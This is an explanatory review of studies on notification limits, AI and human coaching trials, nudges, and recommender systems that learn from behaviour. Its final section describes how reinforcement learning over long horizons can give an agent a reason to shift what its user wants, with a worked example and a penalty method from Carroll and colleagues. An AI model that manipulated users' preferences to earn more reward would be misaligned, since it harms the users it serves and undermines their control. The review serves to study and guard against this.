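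### Batches, limits and blocks

Some tools help by holding notifications back. In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) assigned 237 people to receive their notifications for two weeks as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all. People who got three batches a day reported being more attentive and productive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than people who got notifications as usual. Hourly batches had little effect. People who got no notifications gained few of the benefits and felt more anxious about what they might be missing.

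Kushlev and Dunn found something similar for email in *Checking Email Less Frequently Reduces Stress* (2015). They asked 124 adults to check their email three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another. Participants reported less stress in the week they limited their checking. In both experiments, people rated themselves and knew which condition they were in, so their expectations may explain some of the benefit.

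These findings support the scheduled briefing that OpenAI adopted when it ended Pulse, but not the filtering that usually comes with it. Batching delivers every message later, whereas the translator's briefing leaves most of them out. The anxiety in the group without notifications suggests that people may not relax unless they trust that the missing messages will reach them eventually.

The best evidence on self-imposed limits comes from *Digital Addiction* (2022), a study of about 2,000 American smartphone users by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. Some of the users got an app feature that let them set their own daily time limits on other apps. They could change the limits from the following day, and nobody paid them to use the feature. Over 12 weeks it cut their time on social media, web browsers and YouTube by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Compared with most work on this subject, the study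 was large and long, and it measured actual phone use.

Many people set binding limits on their phone use, which they would have no reason to do if they already used their phones exactly as much as they wished. This suggests that their actual use differed from what they wanted when planning ahead.

Blocking distractions at work has had more mixed results. In *Effects of Individual Differences in Blocking Workplace Distractions* (2018), Mark, Czerwinski and Iqbal followed 32 office workers through a normal week and then a week with distracting websites blocked. On average, the workers felt more focused and productive in the second week. Those who felt less in control of their work gained the most. Those who already had good control reported a heavier workload, and they worked for longer stretches without getting up, which left them more stressed. They had apparently been using the distractions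 as breaks. Because everyone had the normal week first, other changes between the weeks could explain part of the difference.

### Workplace agents before language models

Microsoft researchers built several agents similar to today's products. *Design and Evaluation of Intelligent Agent Prototypes for Assistance with Focus and Productivity at Work* (2020), by Grover, Rowan and colleagues, describes one that helped people reserve calendar time for important tasks, stepped in when they got distracted, and asked them to reflect on their mood and goals each day. Forty employees spent three weeks trying a text version, a version with an animated face and an existing Microsoft product. They scheduled 134% more time for focused work with the text version than with the existing product, and 110% more with the animated version. Several thought the face was unnecessary. The increase in scheduled time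 doesn't show that people used it well.

Another Microsoft agent, SwitchBot, held a short conversation with workers at the start and end of each day to help them settle into work and detach from it afterwards. Williams, Kaur and colleagues (2018) tested it with 34 office workers for 14 days in *Supporting Workplace Detachment and Reattachment with Conversational Intelligence*. With SwitchBot, people sent fewer emails after hours than usual and spent more of their first hour at work in productivity software. The improvement lasted better when the conversations were about how people felt about their work than when they were about tasks. These changes in behaviour are more convincing than ratings, but the study was small and short.

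### AI coaches compared with people

Human coaching is a high standard for judging software. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, a 2026 trial discussed below, cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials which found that coaching had an average effect of about 0.59.

In *Coaching at Scale*, Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022) had 75 people use a chatbot coach called Vici for six months and measured their goal attainment, resilience, wellbeing and stress eight times. The chatbot helped people reach their goals but had no measurable effect on resilience, wellbeing or stress. Schimpf and colleagues report in their literature review that, in this line of research, people using a chatbot did about as well on their goals as people with human coaches.

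A direct comparison with human coaches was less favourable to chatbots. *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching* (de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack, 2026) followed 114 managers, nearly all from one international education company, from April to July 2024. Each manager named two goals. In May, one group had four weekly one-hour Zoom sessions with an experienced coach, another had a WhatsApp chatbot that combined a fixed script with questions written by a language model, and a third waited until June for a human coach. By the end of May, human coaching had improved self-rated success on the two goals by 0.63 and 0.75 compared with waiting. The chatbot's effects, 0.20 and 0.22, were not statistically significant.

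Twelve of the 37 managers assigned to the chatbot never used it, and four of them asked for a human instead. Only one of the 38 assigned to a human coach didn't take up the coaching. When de Haan and colleagues left out everyone who hadn't taken part as planned, the chatbot's effects rose to 0.42 and 0.25 but still weren't significant. The trial was designed to detect an effect of about 0.7, so it would usually miss one of 0.3. It therefore shows that these managers did better with human coaches, but doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from the chatbot.

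Part of the gap could come from disappointment, since the chatbot group knew that colleagues were getting a human coach. De Haan and colleagues cite evidence against this from an experiment in which 81 students had a human coach, a supposed AI coach or no coaching. The supposed AI was a human coach using an avatar and a distorted voice, and it worked as well as the undisguised coaches. If that result carries over to managers, the chatbot did worse because its coaching was worse. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but a third of the managers never opened the chatbot, and a better model wouldn't help them.

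The trial's measure of success is also a problem. Line managers rated progress on the same goals for participants who consented, and their ratings correlated with the participants' own at only 0.18 for one goal and 0.29 for the other. Most coaching trials don't collect ratings from a second person.

### Trials of language-model coaches

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) is the clearest test of a language-model coach on ordinary working people. The researchers randomly assigned 517 employed adults in the UK and the US to three groups and had them each set three goals for the coming month. One group typed in their goals with no help. Another first answered written questions about their career, what energised them and what mattered most to them. The third spent about 22 minutes discussing much the same topics with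 "Leon", a coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

Two weeks later, 323 people remained in the analysis. On a seven-point scale, the Leon group rated their progress at 3.45, the questionnaire group at 3.34 and the unaided group at 3.02. The Leon group reported clearly more progress than the unaided group (d = 0.33), but only slightly more than the questionnaire group (d = 0.08), a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the benefit may therefore come from structured reflection, which written questions on a sheet of paper can also prompt.

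People in the questionnaire group had to stay for at least 20 minutes, and 53 of them dropped out during the first session, more than in the other groups combined. Those who remained were probably more motivated than average, which would make the questionnaire look better in this comparison than it is.

Talking to Leon did make people agree more strongly that the system would hold them accountable, and those who felt this more tended to report more progress. This fits a meta-analysis of 138 experiments, cited by Schimpf and colleagues, in which monitoring progress helped people reach goals (d = 0.40), and helped more when they reported their progress to others. But Leon's users faced no consequences if they did no work, and their feeling of accountability may fade within a few months as they notice this.

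In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) checked behaviour with an Apple Watch. Fifty-four people who wanted to be more active used an exercise app for four weeks. Both versions of the app had weekly plans, reminders and a lock-screen garden that grew as the user completed workouts. One version also had a language-model coach, Beebo, that discussed plans, changed them on request and wrote the notifications.

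Across the two groups, people walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before, and the share who met the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 36% to 72%. Beebo made no clear difference. Its users gained fewer steps than the others, though their activity held up slightly better from week to week. Either difference could be due to chance, because the study was too small to detect modest effects. Both groups used an app, so the overall improvement may be partly due to the payments of at least $126, the interviews or the arrival of summer.

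Beebo did seem to change how people thought about exercise. Its users became more convinced that their activity was good for them, and in interviews they were more forgiving of themselves when they missed a session. But when asked what kept them going, participants mostly credited the plans, the garden and the notifications rather than the chat. One said Beebo was "talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce it.

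The group with Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the other group, but with no detectable gain in activity. A company that judged the two versions by engagement would have favored Beebo. People's preferences can mislead in the same way. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, 68% of 632 people preferred a model's exercise messages to those written by experts, but the comparison didn't test whether either set got anyone to exercise.

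AI coaching has done better in structured health programmes. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a review, reports a 12-month trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) that compared an AI-led diabetes prevention programme with one led by human coaches. In the AI group, 12.6% of 183 people reached a joint target for weight loss and exercise, against 12.4% of 185 in the human group. More people also finished the AI programme, 64% against 50%. The two programmes performed alike, but the trial had no untreated group, so it doesn't show how much either helped. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, finds mixed evidence overall, with somewhat more consistent results for short-term changes in health behaviour. Health programmes have an advantage over a general assistant because people already agree on what counts as success in them.

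### Why effects shrink at scale

Methods tested in small studies often have smaller effects when governments or companies use them on everyone. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) measured this for nudges, using the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that run behavioural experiments for government agencies. The records covered 126 trials and 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, an increase of about 8% over the comparison group. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, or about 33%.

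Selective publication can produce a gap like this without any dishonesty. Suppose a nudge really adds 1.4 points, and many teams test it in trials with a standard error of 4 points. A result must be at least 7.8 points to be statistically significant, so if journals publish only significant successes, every published estimate will be far above the true effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap. Differences in the nudges themselves explained most of the rest.

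Publication bias is also behind a dispute over the average effect of nudging. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of d = 0.43, but noted signs of publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data that year in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*. Using a method that averages over many models of how results might go missing, they estimated an effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

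The government trials help settle this because they include the failures. An increase of 1.4 percentage points from a base of about 17% is equivalent to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.05, close to the figure from Maier and colleagues. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely in almost every category, so an average near zero can include some nudges that work well and many that do nothing. A gain of 1.4 points can also be well worth having if it takes only an extra sentence in a letter.

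The figure of 0.05 doesn't apply directly to personal agents, because nudge units mostly send a few standard messages to people who didn't ask for them, whereas an agent knows its user, who chose to use it. But an agent also nudges every day, and nudges can fade with repetition. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) cites both this fading and the shrinkage at scale as reasons to test its own AI-written nudges on live platforms. Selective publication is also less of a concern for recent coaching trials, since the Bloom and WhatsApp chatbot trials were both published despite disappointing results. For coaches, the bigger loss at scale may come from people who never start or soon stop, as the managers did.

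### Who chose the goal

A tool that helps people reach their goals can benefit them only if the goals are good. The studies differ in who chose the goal, and effect sizes don't show who did.

| Study | What people were working towards | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Milkman and colleagues | A flu vaccination | The employer |
| Klasnja and colleagues | More walking | The researchers, for volunteers |
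| Allcott and colleagues | Less time on certain apps | Each user |
| de Haan and colleagues | Two goals | Each manager |
| Schimpf and colleagues | Three goals for the month | Each user, alone or with the coach |
| Jörke and colleagues | A weekly exercise plan | Each user, within an exercise programme |
| Mathioudakis and colleagues | Weight loss and exercise | The health programme |

In some experiments, researchers choose the goal and users have no say in it. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) describes a five-week trial with 233 participants, in which an AI agent wrote personalised messages to get university residents in Beijing to save electricity and hot water. The participants may not have shared that goal, so a trial like this can test whether software changes people's behaviour, but not whether it helps them do what they intend.

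A coach can influence users' choices even when users make the final decision. In the trial of Leon, everyone was told to set career goals, but 40% of the goals set with the coach had nothing to do with careers, compared with 13% in the unaided group and 11% in the questionnaire group. Leon had instructions to follow the user's lead if other things mattered more. Schimpf and colleagues think the conversation may have brought out priorities that people really cared about. One finding supports this: Leon's users who set at least one non-career goal reported a better fit between their goals and their own interests and values than users who set only career goals. But people who care more about their goals may also be more willing to argue with a career coach, and nobody asked users months later whether they were glad of the change.

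Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, tested what happens when software chooses people's goals. They recruited 470 American adults who hadn't made New Year's resolutions and asked them to write at least 100 words about the past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own. The other half received three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had generated based on what they had written, and retyped them word for word so that both groups did some typing.

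The AI's goals scored much higher than the goals people wrote themselves on the usual checklist (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound), with 4.69 out of 5 against 3.70. But people felt much less committed to the AI's goals (d = 1.19) and much less that the goals were their own (d = 1.38). Of the 332 people who came back two weeks later, 72.8% of those with their own goals said they had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI goals. People with AI goals also remembered them less well, even though these goals contained more numbers and deadlines.

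Chi and colleagues conclude that people need to write a goal themselves to feel that it is theirs, and that this feeling drives them to act. People who felt more ownership at the start were more likely to act later, but this accounted for only about a third of the gap between the groups. A simpler explanation is that the AI often picked the wrong goals. It had only one short reflection to work from, and its goals scored much lower than self-written ones on whether they reflected "what I truly want" (4.92 against 6.30 out of 7). The experiment changed both who picked the goal and who worded it, so it can't separate the two effects. Researchers could separate them by having the AI reword goals that people had picked, or by having people reword the AI's picks.

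If the trouble was poor choices, an agent with a year of a user's mail and notes might choose better, but more information won't help if the trouble was that people hadn't written the goals themselves. In that case the agent should ask questions and comment on drafts instead of supplying finished goals, as Chi and colleagues recommend. They also found that the loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with little confidence in their own abilities than among confident people. They expect less confident people to be the most likely to ask an AI for help, much as Parrott handed over the part of the job that was going badly.

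Most of what a priority-setting agent does falls between what these experiments tested. When the agent puts the contract above the reply to her sister, it gives the translator no new goal, since she had already taken on both, but it does more than remind her because it chooses which comes first that morning. In none of these trials did researchers randomly assign people to have software make that choice for them and then ask whether they had spent their time on the right things.

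Two larger trials will fill in other gaps. *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, a registered trial due to run until July 2027, compares the two kinds of coach at a large financial services firm. A University of Oxford team plans to study an AI coach among 38,000 office employees in 96 countries over 18 months, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI, performance, and wellbeing*. That should be long enough to see whether the effects fade and large enough to detect small ones. The team will survey stress and job satisfaction, but its performance data will be pay, promotions and departures, which employers record. By these measures, an employee who used the coach to get home earlier would not count as a success.

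## Why can an agent learn from behaviour and still mistake what its user wants?

People often do things they would rather not do, and an agent that learns from their behaviour learns from those lapses too. Behaviour is still tempting to use as evidence because there is so much of it. The translator may tell her agent what matters to her a few times a year, but she opens, ignores, accepts or dismisses something every few minutes.

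Recommender systems have long learned from users' behaviour, and many users regret the time they spend on them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that a platform can make people worse off even if its owners want only to make users happy, when they can observe only what users do. They argue that the common explanation, that companies put advertising revenue ahead of users, is therefore incomplete.

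In their analogy, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would have seen the same behaviour, but refilling it would probably have been right.

### Why longer sessions can be worth less

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the user as two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while the reflective self thinks ahead and would like to stop at a sensible point. The user goes through a series of items, such as videos, and four numbers describe what happens:

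- p is the chance that an item appeals to impulse, which carries the user to the next item without any decision.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item while the reflective self still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the same time.

At first the user wants to be there and gains v − W from each item on average. The chance of losing interest after each item is 1 − q, so this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. From then on the items are worth nothing, but the user leaves only when one of them fails to appeal to impulse. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes time worth W. Altogether:

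session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The user wants 1/0.2 = 5 items and gains 5 × (2 − 1) = 5 from them. If p is 0.5, impulse adds 0.5/0.5 = 1 item, so the session lasts 6 items and has a net value of 5 − 1 = 4. If the platform moves to content with more pull and p rises to 0.8, impulse adds 0.8/0.2 = 4 items, so the session lasts 9 items and has a net value of 5 − 4 = 1. The platform records a 50% increase in use, even though the session's net value to the user has fallen by three-quarters.

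Use can also rise for a good reason. If p stays at 0.5 but the videos hold the user's interest for longer, so that q rises to 0.875, the user wants 8 items, watches 9 and gains 7.

| | p | q | Items watched | Items wanted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Stronger pull | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
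| Strongest pull the user will put up with | 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the number of items watched can't distinguish a session worth 1 from a session worth 7.

The last row shows the result when a platform can change only p and sets it to make sessions as long as possible. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in this case, the content that keeps people longest leaves them with no net benefit. If p goes any higher, a user who can foresee the session's outcome stays away. As p rises, the platform would see use climb steadily and then drop to nothing, as when someone who spent hours a day on an app suddenly deletes it.

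Content can also keep people longer because it is inefficient. Viewers watch more videos when a long instructional series answers their question than when one short video does. But engagement can be a good guide to what users want, for example when none of the available content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable.

The model is based on the assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, and this can be wrong. For instance, some of the office workers Mark, Czerwinski and Iqbal studied had apparently been using distracting websites as breaks. An agent that treated every unplanned click as a lapse would misjudge these workers.

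### From videos to accepted suggestions

An agent that learns from accepted suggestions can make the same mistake. Suppose the translator's agent offers her a string of small jobs one morning, such as filing a receipt, confirming a dental appointment and answering a one-line email. She accepts nearly all of them because saying yes is easier than going back to a difficult paragraph. In the model, p is the chance that she takes on another job by reflex, and q is the chance that small jobs are still worth her time. Finishing one is worth v, and spending the same few minutes on Thursday's translation would have been worth W.

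If an agent's suggestions become more tempting, its user may do nine of the suggested jobs instead of six and fall behind on her translation work, yet the agent would record nine successes. Coco, a desktop agent that learns from its user's reactions, also counts each accepted offer as a correct decision. An agent that learned this way could even raise its score by being inefficient. If it asked her to approve a hotel booking in five steps when one would do, it would count five correct decisions instead of one.

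A personal agent does have an advantage over a video platform, because it can check the results of much of what it helps with. It can see whether the translator signed the contract by noon and delivered the translation on Thursday, but there is no similar record of whether she neglected her sister.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out whether people keep using it on impulse or because they value its content. It can survey people after sessions to see whether longer sessions leave them more satisfied. It can ask how much time they meant to spend and compare that with how much they did. It can also insert a break, which will stop many people who were continuing on impulse but few who want to continue. The translator's agent could stop offering small jobs after the third one. If she goes straight back to the translation, her earlier acceptances were probably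 poor evidence of her priorities.

### What people click and what they endorse

The best-known test of engagement ranking against users' stated preferences is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the feed that Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

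Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political tweets were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm's feed kept people on the site for longer.

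Behaviour was a poor guide to what users wanted from political content, although it was passable on average, and a single satisfaction score would have hidden the difference. A personal agent could likewise be right about nearly all of the translator's mail while still being consistently wrong about her family.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's tweets by the user's own answers. The new feeds had less anger and less hostility between political camps, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Each user had only about twenty tweets to rank, so a larger selection might have given a different result. Still, the result suggests that what people ask for can differ from what they would defend after reflection.

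In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources but didn't engage with such posts significantly more. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting a flood of similar ones.

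This study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues kept only people who had it, 20 in the final sample. The threshold for inclusion was also low: people qualified if they engaged with a low-quality post after giving that type of content one coin or none, when an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins.

In interviews, the same 20 people arranged posts into an ideal news feed. They put trustworthy sources at the top, and their order resembled a ranking by engagement even less than a random order did. They found the feeds they had arranged more satisfying than the engagement ranking. However, each person was designing for one of three fictional young adults, and people may pick worthier reading for somebody else than for themselves.

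In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) re-ranked people's own Twitter feeds by how much weight each user gave to values such as caring, achievement and novelty. Across 188 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the original, with an average correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

That difference shows that ranking by engagement selects different posts from ranking by stated values, but not which feed is better for people. In blind comparisons, participants could recognise the feed based on their values, but they did so less well as they combined more values. An agent that balances many of its user's goals could likewise produce a list in which she no longer recognises any of them.

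### The reminder that kept people awake

Learning from behaviour can even defeat an attempt to help people use a product less. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In 2022 the company had 28 celebrities record clips, most of them under 30 seconds, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

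From 29 April to 6 May, the company raised the ranking score of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. This made a clip more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it, and the boost ended for each user once a clip had appeared. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the users with the boost received a reminder, against 2% of those without it.

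During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received one only because of the boost. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign, although the difference in total use disappeared after about six weeks. Users who never opened the app during those hours showed no change, which is consistent with the boost working as planned.

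A half-minute clip can't fill that much time by itself. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender learned from people's responses to it. Before the campaign, the system had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little chance to learn that these users liked them. The reminder featured a celebrity, and their responses to it gave the system new evidence about their tastes. The system then adjusted their feeds, which became harder to stop watching. It learned only from how people reacted to the clip, not from the clip's advice to stop watching.

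Two findings support this account. After the boost ended, people's feeds still contained a larger share of videos from categories that tend to appear alongside celebrity content. The campaign's ranking change didn't apply to live streams, and live-stream viewing stayed the same. If the clips had simply made people like the app more, live-stream viewing should have risen too.

Other details fit the researchers' explanation less well. The share of gaming videos in people's feeds rose by about 3.9% relative to its usual level, both during and after the campaign, whereas the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5% during it and 0.6% afterwards. Some of the shift might reflect what people like to watch late at night, whatever their reason for staying up later. The researchers couldn't look inside the recommender to check. Their explanation is most convincing for the weeks after the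 campaign, when the boost had ended. During the campaign, the clips may also have increased use directly, by giving some people a kind of video they had been missing.

Luo and colleagues didn't measure sleep or satisfaction. They describe the new feeds as better matched to people's tastes, which may be true. But in terms of Kleinberg's model, figures for time spent don't show whether people found more videos they were glad to watch (a higher q) or more they couldn't resist (a higher p). Even good videos may not be worth the time at three in the morning, when W includes a night's sleep.

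A personal agent could misread responses to its own reminders in the same way. Suppose the agent reminds the translator at nine in the evening that she wanted to stop work. She picks up her phone to read the reminder, then answers two emails. If the agent counts the opened reminder and the answered emails as successes, it will learn that nine is a good time to contact her. To avoid this mistake, it has to judge the reminder by whether she stopped work.

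### What people leave out when asked

Relying on what the user says could avoid these errors but cause others, because people are often bad at saying what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

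To compare instructions with choices, Ellis and Huang asked 267 US adults to pick one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that might make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received a person's choices, and another received that person's instructions. The researchers compared both agents' predictions with the person's own choices in 13 new pairs.

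With no information about the person, an agent was right 65% of the time. The agent with the written instructions was right 71% of the time, and the agent with the choices was right 74% of the time. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder or more revealing pairs, but not if they were easy choices, where nearly everybody picks the same lottery.

The weakness lay mostly in how people wrote. When Claude turned a person's 13 choices into a written description, an agent using that description was right 73% of the time, so words could convey most of the information. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Excluding people for whom the two agents did equally well, 56% chose the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance.

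This experiment's design favours choices because it scores an agent on how well it predicts further choices. An agent that correctly predicted the party guest would finish the chips would score well. Lotteries also involve little of the temptation that makes people act against their plans, and Ellis and Huang leave cases such as impatience to future research. Their result shows that instructions are incomplete, but it doesn't show that behaviour is a better guide when people regret what they do.

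Even a clear statement can be hard to apply. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data on 1,396 people who reported how much seven qualities mattered to them in an AI's answers and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. People who prized a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, but they didn't favour answers that scored higher on measures of it taken from the text. Their general values were little help in predicting which concrete features they would reward. If the translator says that family comes first, her agent still has to work out whether that means answering her sister before signing the contract, keeping Sundays free or taking on more paid work.

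Good questions can fill some of these gaps. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky, then randomly assigned them to one of two ways of improving the description. One group answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they liked in a post. The other group wrote a new description alone, using a list of similar points to consider. A program built feeds from both the old and new descriptions, and each person compared their two feeds side by side.

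In the interview group, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, 29% preferred the feed from their original description and 23% had no preference. The written list made no clear difference, as 33% preferred the new feed and 28% preferred the old one. The interviewer's questions often revealed basic details that people had left out. One person had asked for news about "my community" and specified northeast Ohio only when the interviewer asked where that was.

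The trial compared the interview's result with each person's first attempt at a description. No group had a feed that had learned from their behaviour, so the trial shows that an interview improves what people say they want, but not that the result beats learning from what they do. Some people found the feed produced after the interview repetitive, and one who wanted Star Wars posts got fewer of them than before, probably because the program was also trying to satisfy less important wishes. People who had been interviewed also rated the posts from their original description lower than the other group did, apparently because thinking hard about what they wanted had made them harder to please.

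Interviews cannot uncover some preferences because the person has not formed them yet. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a consumer who learns her own tastes from what a provider offers her. She learns most when the provider offers goods one at a time, since she can then tell what she liked. If the offers are too similar or always come in the same combinations, she learns little from further experience.

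The translator, for instance, may never have taught a class, so she can't say whether she would enjoy it. If her agent hides teaching offers because she has never accepted one, neither of them will find out. The video platform similarly lacked information about celebrity videos before the sleep campaign.

### Which signal suits which priority

Behaviour is a good guide to what a user wants in small, frequent matters where the user soon sees the result and has little to regret. Examples are how long the morning briefing should be, which newsletters to include and whether reminders work better before or after lunch. People find such tastes tedious to describe, and the lottery experiment suggests that a few well-chosen decisions may reveal as much as written instructions do.

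An agent should give more weight to what the user has said when she has set a limit or made a long-term commitment. The translator asked for free evenings because she knew she would be tempted to give them up. An agent that relaxed the rule each time she accepted evening work would remove it just when she needed it. Her behaviour is also weak evidence of how much her sister matters to her, because the agent rarely sees her weigh that relationship against anything else, and the harm from neglecting it builds up slowly.

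Broad values such as "family first" need both a statement and some concrete cases. On a quiet afternoon, the agent could show its user five real items from the past week and ask which she wishes she had dealt with first. Her choices would be easier to apply than a slogan because they concern real things, and she would make them without a ringing phone or an easy "accept" button in front of her. To learn about things she has never tried, the agent can occasionally include an unfamiliar offer and ask her afterwards what she thought of it.

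What she says and what she does will sometimes still conflict, and language models differ in how they resolve this. In the lottery experiment, predictions based on choices disagreed with those based on instructions about a quarter of the time. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both kinds of information, it followed the instructions in 67% of these cases when running on Claude, but in only 49% when running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If a user changed models, her agent might follow her rule about evenings less often, even though she hadn't changed the rule.

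If the translator accepts three evening jobs in a row, she may have lapsed or changed her mind, as with Gonzalez's fourth project. The agent has to ask her which, preferably when no client is waiting for an answer.

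## Can training give an agent a reason to change what its user wants?

If the translator begins to accept evening jobs, her agent may have helped to change her mind by showing her such jobs for months. This would be a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that a system's own behaviour helped to cause. Friends and newspapers cause such shifts too, often by accident. Training can give an agent a reason to cause them, because the agent may score better once its user wants different things.

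Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries different behaviours, a program gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring behaviours more common. The agent doesn't need to intend anything for this to work. Which behaviours become more common depends heavily on the horizon, the period over which training adds up the reward.

### Ten weeks of suggestions

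Suppose the agent makes 100 suggestions a week and its reward is the number the translator accepts. She values deep work, meaning long stretches without interruption. If the agent respects that, she accepts 40 suggestions a week. If it pushes small urgent tasks instead, they irritate her and she accepts only 30 in the first week. But by the end of that week they have gotten her used to working in short bursts, and she accepts 80 a week from then on.

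If training counts one week of reward, the agent earns more by respecting her deep work (40 acceptances) than by changing what she wants (30). If it counts ten weeks, respecting her deep work earns 10 × 40 = 400, while changing what she wants earns 30 + 9 × 80 = 750. The change loses the agent 10 acceptances in the first week but gains it 40 in every later week, so it earns more even over two weeks (110 against 80).

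These numbers are made up, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general version for a simple case in which the user can change only once and can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, causing the change will earn more total reward over a long enough horizon, however much it loses at first.

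A short horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Suppose the small tasks are tempting at first, so the translator accepts 50 in the first week, but she then loses faith in the agent and accepts only 20 a week. Pushing the tasks now earns more reward over one week (50 against 40), but leaving her alone earns more over ten (400 against 230). Clickbait works this way, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

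An incentive also has no effect until the agent tries the rewarded behavior during training. An agent that never tries a full week of urgent tasks won't learn that the weeks afterwards go better.

### Penalising the wrong kind of change

If no horizon is safe, developers could try to measure preference shifts and penalise them directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

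The researchers first estimate how a new recommender would shift users' preferences. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model infers each user's preferences from the choices and predicts how those preferences will change as the user sees more items. The researchers can then test a new recommender on simulated users before any real person uses it.

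Next they define "safe shifts", which are preference changes they are willing to trust. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another, the "natural shift", is the change that would happen if a recommender showed items at random. To measure how far a recommender departs from these, they calculate what the items people chose under it would have been worth to the same people with the safe preferences. They add this value for each safe shift to the reward, so a recommender gains less by leading people to value things they otherwise wouldn't.

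In their simulation, the totals came out as follows, in arbitrary units:

| Recommender | Value by users' current preferences (engagement) | Value by their initial preferences | Value by their "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

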